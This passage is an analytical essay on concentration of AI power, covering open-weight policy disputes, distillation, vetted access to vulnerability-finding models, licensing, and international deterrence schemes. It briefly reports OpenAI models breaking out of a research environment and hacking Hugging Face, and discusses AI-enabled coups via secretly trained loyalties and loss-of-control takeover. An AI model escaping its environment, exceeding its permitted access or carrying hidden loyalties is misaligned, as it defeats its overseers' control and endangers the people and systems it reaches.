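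Most of the signatories also stood to gain. Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on, wherever the models come from. Microsoft and Google sell access to open models through their cloud services, and many other signatories wanted to curb the market power of OpenAI and Anthropic, according to The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions*. OpenAI and Google signed late, although both keep their strongest models closed. Anthropic was the only leading American laboratory that refused to sign.

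Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied on 27 July that the company had never sought a ban on open weights. He called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He also thought a ban on American companies using Chinese models would not address the danger he feared most, which was that an authoritarian government could train a powerful model in secret and give it only to its army and police. The ban would not stop criminals either, he argued, because they are unlikely to be "legitimate US businesses".

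Anthropic wanted mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, and tighter controls on chips and on large-scale copying of its models' outputs. Amodei admitted that the tests would work only if China also took part. David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, was among those who accused Anthropic of using safety to protect its business, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*. Anthropic did have a business to protect. Investors had valued it at $965 billion in May, it was preparing to sell shares to the public, and cheap copies of its models directly threatened its revenue. But Amodei opposed a ban on Chinese models, even though one would also have helped Anthropic's business.

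### Whether open weights are enough

In Meta's 10 August essay *The Future is for Everyone*, Zuckerberg made the fullest case that wide access keeps power in check. He wrote that someone who alone had a superintelligent lawyer could win in court even when in the wrong, but that justice would be fairer than it is now if everyone had one. He applied the same reasoning to hackers and businesses. He thought the most dangerous course was for leading laboratories to train powerful models and keep them for themselves.

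The lawyer example works because a court case has two sides with similar tools and a judge between them. The release of an engineered virus has no equivalent of the opposing lawyer. Zuckerberg also assumed that everyone could afford roughly equal use of the technology, an assumption Amodei challenged five days later.

In an exchange on X with the investor Gavin Baker, Amodei wrote that AI is "*structurally* a technology that tends to concentrate power". Models improve as developers spend more on compute, so whoever owns the most chips leads, regardless of law or licence. He thought open weights helped a little but mostly moved power towards those with the most compute, roughly the same leading laboratories and perhaps the hardware suppliers. He preferred rules that restricted the largest companies most, such as a California law that exempts companies below a $500 million threshold.

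Zuckerberg's own essay lends Amodei some support, because both of its arguments about safety depend on who has the chips, even if everybody has the weights. Zuckerberg expects the authorities to stay ahead of criminals by running the same models with more compute. He also fears that a self-improving AI with a fraction of the world's compute could become efficient enough to overpower everyone else's systems combined. His answer is for Meta and other large companies to build enough compute to keep most of it working for ordinary people.

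Amodei's argument doesn't support closed models either, because the developer of a closed model can have the compute and also decide who may use the model, on what terms and for how long.

In a reply that Kahn quoted, Sacks said Amodei thinks the most advanced AI is too powerful to spread widely, whereas Sacks and his allies think it is "too powerful to centralize". He expected a regulator to create long queues for approval and leave the United States behind China. Baker, whose investment firm had signed the July letter, claimed to have heard that Amodei thought Anthropic might one day be the world's only private company. Anthropic called this "complete and utter nonsense". Kahn pointed out that industries such as restaurants and car making have safety rules and still have plenty of competitors, although large firms find it easier to comply.

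### What Washington decided

The Trump administration had considered acting against Chinese models well before Kimi K3. In summer 2025 the Commerce Department circulated draft rules against them, and another proposal would have made American companies that hosted the models liable for security breaches. Officials who opposed regulation blocked both, according to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026).

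After K3, senior officials debated sanctions, a trade blacklist and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with the developers. The Decoder, citing The New York Times, reports that they backed off for the time being after protests from Silicon Valley. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) describes how the administration settled on defending open models in general while accusing Moonshot of theft. The administration also left open-weight models out of its voluntary security tests, according to Nextgov. That is odd on safety grounds, because testing before release is most useful when nobody can withdraw the model afterwards. In mid-August, Amodei still understood that officials planned to test open models as those models approached the frontier.

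By mid-October the US government was restricting its own purchases of Chinese open models. It had not banned them from the commercial market or blacklisted their developers, according to Zhou (2026) in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action*. TechCentral.ie reported on 21 October that federal agencies could no longer use DeepSeek. A House bill would keep Chinese models, and software built on them, out of the whole federal government. The Senate's draft defence bill would bar the Defense Department from using models from ten Chinese developers and anything substantially derived from those models.

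A rule about derived models is hard to apply to published weights. Developers can modify a model, merge it with another or train a new one on its outputs, and the result may show no obvious sign of its origin. Still, American software companies that want government contracts now have a reason to avoid Chinese models altogether.

### How far open weights have spread power

The case for dispersal depends partly on how good open models are. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that they trailed closed models by about four months on average. Mozilla estimated a similar gap of 4.4 months by measuring the longest tasks that models can complete half the time. The best closed models managed tasks 1.74 times as long as the best open ones. The length for closed models was doubling every 5.5 months, so it took them about 4.4 months to grow by that factor.

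On the same figures, open models were improving faster, with task length doubling every 3.9 months. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months. But the gap widens again whenever a closed laboratory releases a new model, so this projection is unreliable.

The gap in ability can also grow while the delay stays the same. The leading models can manage tasks 1.74 times as long as models 4.4 months behind. If automated research doubled the pace of progress for everyone, that ratio would be squared, to about three. Zuckerberg thinks even a two-month advantage is "incredibly valuable", and if he is right, being four months behind may be enough to lose the most profitable work.

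The gap also depends on the task. Mozilla reports that K3 scored 88.3 on a test of command-line computer work, against 88.8 for OpenAI's Sol, and that developers voting blind ranked K3 first for building websites when it came out. K3 was furthest behind Anthropic's Fable 5 in professional knowledge work, by 92 Elo points, which means judges should prefer Fable 5's work about 63 per cent of the time. The models' own developers ran most of these tests.

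Open models account for a large share of use on OpenRouter, a service that lets software developers switch between models from many companies. In August 2026, eight of its ten most heavily used models had open weights, and seven of those eight were Chinese. DeepSeek overtook Google there that month in the number of requests. But OpenRouter's users tend to shop around, and its figures leave out everyone who uses ChatGPT or Gemini directly. A Mozilla survey of developers found that 79 per cent used open models and 71 per cent used closed ones, with half using both. Projects with open models were 12 percentage points less likely to reach customers, and developers most often blamed the cost of infrastructure.

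Customers still pay a great deal for the leading closed models. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $47 billion in May to $65 billion in August, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Kahn. K3 came out between those dates and evidently did not stop that growth.

Open weights have a clearer effect on prices. Mozilla calculates that the lowest price for access to a model as good as GPT-4 fell about sixtyfold in 45 months, though better chips and software also contributed. In August DeepSeek raised its prices for generated text by 2.3 to 4.6 times. If a closed developer does that, customers can only pay or switch models, but any company with enough chips can offer an open-weight model for less than its developer charges.

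Release therefore weakens the developer's control over its own model. The developer can no longer cut off a country, change the model without telling its users or charge whatever it likes. Release does not weaken the companies that own data centres, and may well bring them more business. Similarly, after 1956 Bell's competitors could use its telephone patents for free, but Bell still controlled the customers. American cloud companies are in a strong position if the world runs Chinese models on their computers, which helps explain why so many of them signed the July letter.

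### Misuse and defence

It is hard to measure how much harm open models do. In his July statement for Anthropic, Amodei pointed out that their use is very difficult to monitor. The developer of a closed model can notice that a customer is planning a break-in and close the account, but nobody else sees what people ask a model running on their own computers. A shortage of documented attacks is therefore weak evidence that open models are safe.

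The open letter Microsoft published makes a similar point about closed models, which people can also misuse without outsiders finding out. Their developers have the records but may have commercial reasons not to publish them, so any comparison of the harm from open and closed models is partly guesswork.

A developer can try to make a model safer before publishing it. Meta gave Muse Spark Open extra safety training and reported strong safeguards in the risk categories it measured, but users may be able to undo such training. Keeping dangerous material out of a model's training should be harder to undo, because users would have to supply the missing knowledge themselves. Much of the knowledge needed for hacking, however, is on the internet.

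Evidence that open models help defenders is also thin. Zuckerberg says that Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, relied on widely available open models to patch vulnerabilities after a security incident. Kahn reports that models from OpenAI, a closed developer, had hacked the company in July after breaking out of a research environment. A security team with its own copy of a model also doesn't have to worry that a provider will refuse a request because it looks like an attack. But the Hugging Face case is a single incident, described by the head of a company that publishes open models, and it can't show whether attackers or defenders gain more overall.

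Amodei doubts that defenders always gain, especially in biology. He worries that a capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with easily bought materials, while developing and distributing a vaccine would take years even with enormous resources. Software companies, by contrast, can often fix a flaw within days and send the repair to every customer.

Zuckerberg replied that people have been able to make harmful compounds for decades and have rarely done so. He proposed controlling dangerous materials, speeding up the approval of new medicines, and changing course if harmful cases began to appear. A company with a closed model could change course by altering the service, but if the model's weights were already public, it could only hold back the next model. Waiting for evidence of harm is reasonable for hacking, where most incidents are limited and people learn from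 them, but much less reasonable for an epidemic, where the first incident might kill millions.

### Copying without permission

Even if a company keeps its model's weights secret, other developers can copy some of the model's abilities through *distillation*. A developer asks a strong model many questions, collects the answers and trains its own model to give similar ones. The answers are especially useful if they include the strong model's reasoning. The resulting model is usually weaker than the original, but training it takes far less compute than starting from scratch.

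In April 2026 Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, accused foreign organisations, mainly in China, of distilling American models on an industrial scale (PBS, 2026). Amodei says distillation can bring Chinese models within a few months of the best American ones but can't make them equal. If so, the free models that disperse Anthropic's power depend partly on Anthropic's own work.

Distillation is also an ordinary method of making AI models. Meta used it to make Muse Glimmer from its own Muse Spark. Zuckerberg argues that "you can learn from anything you can observe", and the July letter's signatories asked policymakers not to confuse distillation with theft. Critics of Anthropic noted that it had paid $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over pirated books. The dispute is over scale and deception, since someone collecting a model's answers to train another model looks much like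 any other customer until the number of requests becomes enormous.

In October, Anthropic stopped customers from altering the record of a conversation, a method they could use to extract a model's reasoning, and introduced a system to detect mass copying. Zhou reports that these defences cut the amount of reasoning that copiers could extract by 90 to 99 per cent and led Anthropic to ban tens of thousands of accounts. The company admitted that the defences reduced its revenue and might inconvenience honest users, and it warned that copiers would move to other providers unless those companies adopted similar defences.

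If such defences work, the four-month gap may grow. Amodei argues that distillation lets Chinese companies build much better models than their chip supply would ordinarily allow, so without it, American limits on chip sales would hold them back more.

A rival that stole a model's weights would gain more than it could through distillation, because it would have the original model with all its abilities. Even a model the size of K3, in the compressed form described earlier, would fit on a portable drive. In his 2024 post, Zuckerberg argued that America's adversaries were good enough at espionage to steal closed models, so keeping the weights private would mainly keep them from everyone else.

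Theft would spread a model less widely than a release, however. A government that stole a leading model would probably keep it secret, as Moscow did with the bomb design that Fuchs supplied. The theft would end the developer's monopoly, but only by adding one powerful state with enough chips to use the model on a large scale. Smaller companies and countries would gain nothing, and the developer might not know it had a new rival.

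## Proposals to share advanced AI without publishing it

The developer of a closed model can choose who uses it. In 2026 the leading American laboratories gave selected outsiders early access to models that were unusually good at finding *vulnerabilities*, software flaws that let attackers break in.

### Defenders first

In early April Anthropic offered its model Claude Mythos Preview to organisations that look after important software. *Project Glasswing* names eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and mentions more than 40 others. Participants paid $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, though Anthropic set aside up to $100 million in free use.

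The plan was to find and repair flaws before attackers had anything similar. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2 June 2026) predicted that many other companies would have models of this class within 6 to 12 months. The first 50 or so partners had already found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and checking and repairing them had become the slow part. Anthropic then invited about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, provided they met its security requirements.

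A partner that uses Mythos to repair a widely used program protects everyone who installs the update, including people who will never use Mythos themselves. But this protection does little to prevent a monopoly, because a hospital with safer software has no more influence over Anthropic than before. If Anthropic ends the hospital's access to Mythos, the hospital keeps only the repairs.

OpenAI took a different approach a week after Anthropic's launch. It said in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) that it was neither practical nor appropriate to "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". It planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams by checking their identities against published criteria, and to give a more permissive model to users who proved more about themselves. OpenAI still warned that it might restrict customers whose use it could not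 see.

An approved user could cheat by lending its account to an attacker. Anthropic's main protection is to keep customers' data for 30 days by default so that it can look for misuse. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, this later version, which only vetted organisations can use, is the same underlying model as the more widely available Fable 5.2. Fable has safeguards that block or limit dangerous work, so the vetted organisations are largely receiving an exemption from those safeguards.

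Europeans complained most about being left out. In May, Payment Expert's *Anthropic briefs FSB as European banks remain locked out* (2026) reported that Anthropic would instead describe the dangers to the Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial regulators. Anthropic also declined to meet members of the European Parliament and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. Meanwhile, IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* reported that OpenAI had offered the Commission access to its own new model.

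ENISA received Mythos 5 in September, three months after Anthropic's selected partners, as Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026) reported. If defenders had a head start of 6 to 12 months, as Anthropic forecast, the agency waited for a quarter to half of it. The Commission and ENISA have promised a "blueprint for access" to such models by the end of 2026, according to Linklaters' *ECB tells EU banks to submit AI defence plans*. The blueprint will only be guidance, so it can't oblige an American company to give anyone access.

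### Washington takes over the list

The US order of 12 June took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline. Some organisations, including Cisco and the industrial security company Dragos, kept the earlier Mythos Preview, while ENISA lost its access, according to Constantin's *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* (2026). Security specialists soon called for the government to lift the ban, arguing that it put defenders at a disadvantage, as iTnews reported in *Security leaders say lift export controls for Anthropic's Mythos-class models*.

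On 26 June OpenAI said it was restricting its new model at the Trump administration's request. Hours later Anthropic announced that the government had approved a limited release of Mythos 5, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026). The Business Times' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to ‘trusted’ US organizations* (2026) reported that more than 100 American companies and institutions were on the list of approved recipients.

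Two people told CNBC that by mid-July the Trump administration was deciding which companies could use the newest models (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). A White House official told CNBC that the government did not approve private companies' releases.

In August the government finished a voluntary framework for testing AI models but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. A coalition of left- and right-wing groups asked to see it. Stan (2026) points out in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that large companies had read the framework, while open-source developers had largely been left out. Companies were also competing to become "trusted partners" with early access, but The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* describes the rules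 as a mystery outside the administration. In October it was still unclear which models the framework covered, according to Conner's (2026) *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*.

Allied governments also found that their access depended on the US government. In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests models for dangerous abilities, until American officials had reviewed them (Stan 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). The administration dropped the request in October, according to a Telegraph story summarised in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026).

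Selective access therefore moved control from two companies to one branch of one government within about three months. An elected government has a better claim than a company to decide who may use a dangerous tool. But if officials won't disclose their rules, a company they exclude can hardly show that they treated it unfairly.

### Access for Congress, courts and rivals

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar worry that a small group could use such control to seize power. Anyone seizing power has always needed helpers, such as soldiers, officials and engineers, who may refuse, but advanced AI could do much of their work. A head of state might replace people with AI systems loyal only to that leader. The head of an AI company might train a secret loyalty into systems that the army later buys. A few insiders might keep the AI systems best at hacking, weapons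 design and strategy to themselves until nobody could resist them.

Davidson and his colleagues want developers to share their strongest systems with several independent parties. If Congress, the courts and rival companies had models as good as the president's, the president's advisers couldn't outwit them all. Developers would also write rules against helping with a coup, and auditors would search models for hidden loyalties. Governments would buy AI for critical systems from more than one supplier, so that a single compromised model couldn't control all those systems.

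This spreads the technology much less widely than publication would, and it doesn't arm criminals. Its weakness is that the people it is meant to check may control access to the model. If Congress uses a model through the developer's service, the developer can cut off that access on the day of a coup, or the president can order the developer to do so. A separate custodian could hold a copy of the weights and run it on its own computers, but every extra copy gives spies another place to steal from.

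Equal access also requires equal exemption from safeguards. A congressional investigator using the public version of a model could not compete with an official using a version that never refuses requests. The developer would have to disclose who has such exemptions, including anyone on its own staff.

Several auditors are more likely than one to find a hidden loyalty, especially if they use different tests. If each of five auditors had an independent 30 per cent chance of finding it, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 83 per cent (1 − 0.7^5). If they all used the same test, that chance could stay close to 30 per cent.

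### Compulsory licensing for AI

A government could also force a leading developer to share its technology with competitors, as the 1956 decree forced Bell to. An order to license patents would achieve little, because AI companies protect their models mainly by keeping the weights and training methods secret. A court would instead have to order a company to hand over the weights, teach rivals its methods or sell them access on fair terms.

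An order to hand over weights would be the hardest to reverse. A court could later order a rival to delete its copy, but it couldn't easily check that no copies remained. An order to provide fair access would leave the weights with the developer, but a regulator would have to watch for subtler cheating, such as slow service for competitors or prices that left them no profit. Neither order would help a rival much if it couldn't get enough chips.

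In *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law professors Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman treat AI as a stack of industries, from chips and cloud computing up to models and applications. They would apply the rules that governments have long used for railways and telephone networks, such as a duty to serve all customers on equal terms and a ban on owning businesses at several levels of the stack. These rules would address the main weakness of the Bell decree, which left Bell in control of the customers.

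An American court took a smaller step in September 2025, when Judge Amit Mehta ordered Google, which he had found to be an illegal monopolist in internet search, to share some of its search data with qualified competitors. He also barred exclusive deals to distribute its Gemini AI app. The case had taken nearly five years, a long time in an industry where open models trail the leaders by about four months. Compulsory sharing may also reduce what companies invest in new models. Bell was a regulated monopoly, so its example is poor evidence that AI companies would keep investing as much.

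### Sharing between countries

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) describes several international schemes that borrow from nuclear history. Under Cullen O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace", named after Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace, members would regulate advanced AI at home, share its benefits widely and work together to keep chips from non-members. Emery-Xu and colleagues propose an "NPT+", after the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which a limited number of countries would have advanced AI, accept rules on its use and share the gains with the rest.

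The "benefits" shared under such schemes could mean money, medicines and trained engineers, which poorer countries would keep, or access to a model or a rented data centre, which donors could withdraw. According to Hatz, critics worry that a club of advanced countries would preserve the present ranking of countries.

A joint laboratory would give its members more, because they would own the AI in common. The usual model is CERN, the physics centre near Geneva that European governments fund together. If the laboratory kept working copies in several countries, no single government could cut off the others' access. A member that left would lose the computers but keep its scientists' experience, much as China kept its trained technicians when the Soviet Union withdrew its help in 1960. The most likely way to cheat would be to run a better-funded secret project at home.

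Detecting such a project would probably require counting chips. Hatz reports Mauricio Baker's view that the problem could become about as manageable as nuclear verification if inspectors focused on hardware and governments developed the methods in advance. Sastry and colleagues caution that chips are harder to find than uranium because they are not radioactive, and that nuclear materials have no direct parallel to trained weights, which a developer can release. A country with the weights can skip most of the computing that inspectors would be looking for.

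At a conference in Shanghai in July 2025, Chinese Premier Li Qiang called for a World AI Cooperation Organization and offered the city as its headquarters. President Xi Jinping promoted the idea again at a summit of Asian and Pacific leaders that autumn. China said the organisation would co-ordinate rules and help developing countries catch up, and warned against AI becoming an exclusive game for a few countries and companies. This argument serves China's interests, since American controls restrict its access to chips, but it could still appeal to governments that lost Fable 5 overnight. Such a body could easily provide training and open models. Persuading either great power to put its strongest systems under common control would be much harder, and neither had done so by late 2026.

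Governments could start by sharing safety methods. Hatz describes a study by Jeffrey Ding of American nuclear safety co-operation with the Soviet Union, Russia and China. Ding found that simple safety ideas are fairly easy to share, but that complex ones require engineers to work together and reveal sensitive details, which takes a lot of trust.

### Keeping the lead and setting the terms

Other people want one side to stay ahead until it can decide how to share. In his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei proposed that a coalition of democracies secure its supply of chips, deny them to adversaries and build a clear advantage. The coalition would then offer the benefits of AI to a growing group of countries in return for their support, until its last opponents were better off accepting than competing. He compared the offer to Atoms for Peace.

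Chips are the obvious thing to withhold, since very few companies can make the best ones. The United States began restricting sales to China in 2022, but Chinese developers could still rent American chips in data centres elsewhere. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to close this gap. It requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). According to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), the Chinese developer Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses this access entirely.

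The United States can withhold future chips and cut off rented computing, but it can't retrieve chips already in China. Companies can also evade the controls through smugglers or a front company in a third country. Every restriction gives China another reason to build its own chip industry, so the controls may work best in their early years.

The larger difficulty would come once the lead is secure, when Amodei's coalition would have to offer terms generous enough for China to accept while holding an advantage that would let it impose worse ones later. Stalin faced a similar choice in the Baruch Plan and kept building his bomb. Hatz cites Boudreaux and colleagues, who draw the same lesson for AI, that rivals won't regard a proposal as fair if it locks in one country's advantage. They note that the Non-Proliferation Treaty came only after the two superpowers could destroy each other.

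### Deterrence by sabotage

A strategy of staying ahead assumes that rivals will tolerate falling behind, which *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) disputes. Dan Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang later joined Meta. The paper argues that a state racing to build superintelligence would either lose control of it, endangering everyone, or keep control and have every other state at its mercy. Rivals would have reason to stop the project in either case.

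Hendrycks and colleagues call the resulting stand-off *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction* (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. A rival would start by spying on the project. It might then secretly corrupt the training data or make chips fail more often, which would be hard to distinguish from ordinary faults. If that didn't work, it could openly launch cyberattacks on the cooling or power supply, then bomb the data centre, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI.

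They think defence would be very difficult. Data centres above ground can't be protected from hypersonic missiles. Building one underground would take three to five times as long and push the cost of the whole project to several hundred billion dollars, and it would still be vulnerable to hackers and disloyal staff. They therefore reject an American "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence, which a congressional commission has recommended. Satellites would also easily spot such a project, and many of the researchers it needed would be Chinese nationals.

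Under MAIM, several great powers would have advanced AI, and each could disable the others' most dangerous projects. Hendrycks and colleagues still want to keep chips and dangerous weights away from terrorists and small hostile states. They also want governments to agree in advance what each step of escalation means, build data centres far from cities and allow inspections. AI inspectors might eventually examine a site and report only whether it complied with the rules, which would avoid the Baruch-era problem of inspectors identifying targets for attack. The stand-off is meant to give governments time to make such arrangements, not to last for decades.

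Critics doubt that the comparison with nuclear deterrence holds. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an unmistakable attack, whereas under MAIM a government has to attack a project that has not yet hurt anyone, based on intelligence that may be wrong (Jason Ross Arnold, *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, 2025). That government may overlook a real bid for dominance or sabotage a harmless project.

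False alarms could be common even with good spies. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country has ten large AI projects and one is a bid for monopoly. A rival's intelligence service identifies such a bid 90 per cent of the time and wrongly suspects an ordinary project 20 per cent of the time. On average it will flag 0.9 dangerous projects and 1.8 harmless ones, so if the rival attacked every flagged project, two out of three attacks would hit harmless ones.

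In *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025), Peter Wildeford also doubts that sabotage would be reliable enough to deter anyone. The Stuxnet virus damaged Iran's centrifuges but did not end its enrichment programme. An AI developer could keep copies of its weights elsewhere, and its staff would still know how to train the next model. AI also improves gradually, so there may be no obvious moment when a project becomes intolerable, and a government that waits for one may act too late.

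The nuclear record only partly supports MAIM. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that the United States seriously considered crippling China's bomb programme in the early 1960s. But it held back, and so did the Soviet Union in 1969. Israel and the United States did bomb Iran's enrichment plants in 2025, when Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. Because the United States and China both have nuclear weapons, secret cyberattacks between them are plausible, but open strikes on data centres are much less so. MAIM is therefore more convincing as a warning about what a bid for monopoly might provoke than as a dependable way to prevent one.

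### Where the nuclear analogy is weak

Hatz found 43 works that use nuclear history to draw lessons for AI governance. Their critics, and often the works themselves, point to large differences between the two technologies. Nuclear weapons are a narrow military technology, whereas AI has uses throughout the economy, so a country can't ban it or lock it away without giving up a great deal. AI is mostly software, which is easier to hide than a uranium plant. Private companies lead its development, while governments controlled the early bomb programmes. AI also changes faster than treaties do, and no event like Hiroshima has persuaded governments to agree on the danger.

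These differences most weaken the case for a popular proposal, an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency. The agency has had trouble enforcing its rules even though its inspectors can weigh the physical materials it deals with. Many of the works Hatz reviewed therefore suggest combining features of several institutions or controlling chips instead of software.

Hatz nevertheless defends the analogy, because much of its value does not depend on the two technologies being alike. Nuclear strategy supplies concepts such as deterrence, and the differences between the technologies can show why a policy that worked for uranium would fail for AI. Failed plans can also be instructive. Toby Ord, for example, uses the Soviet spies at Los Alamos to argue against leaving AI safety work until just before powerful systems arrive. If even the security at Los Alamos could not keep rivals far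 behind, an AI developer may have little time left for safety at the end. The history of international control also makes bold proposals easier to discuss, though a plan that governments once took seriously and then rejected is weak evidence that a similar one would work now.

Her selection of studies probably favours this conclusion. She included only works that set out to learn from the nuclear case and examined nuclear history or theory in enough depth. People who thought the comparison useless had little reason to write such a study. As Zaidi and Dafoe acknowledge, there is also only one nuclear history to learn from, and nobody can test how a different decision in 1944 or 1946 would have turned out.
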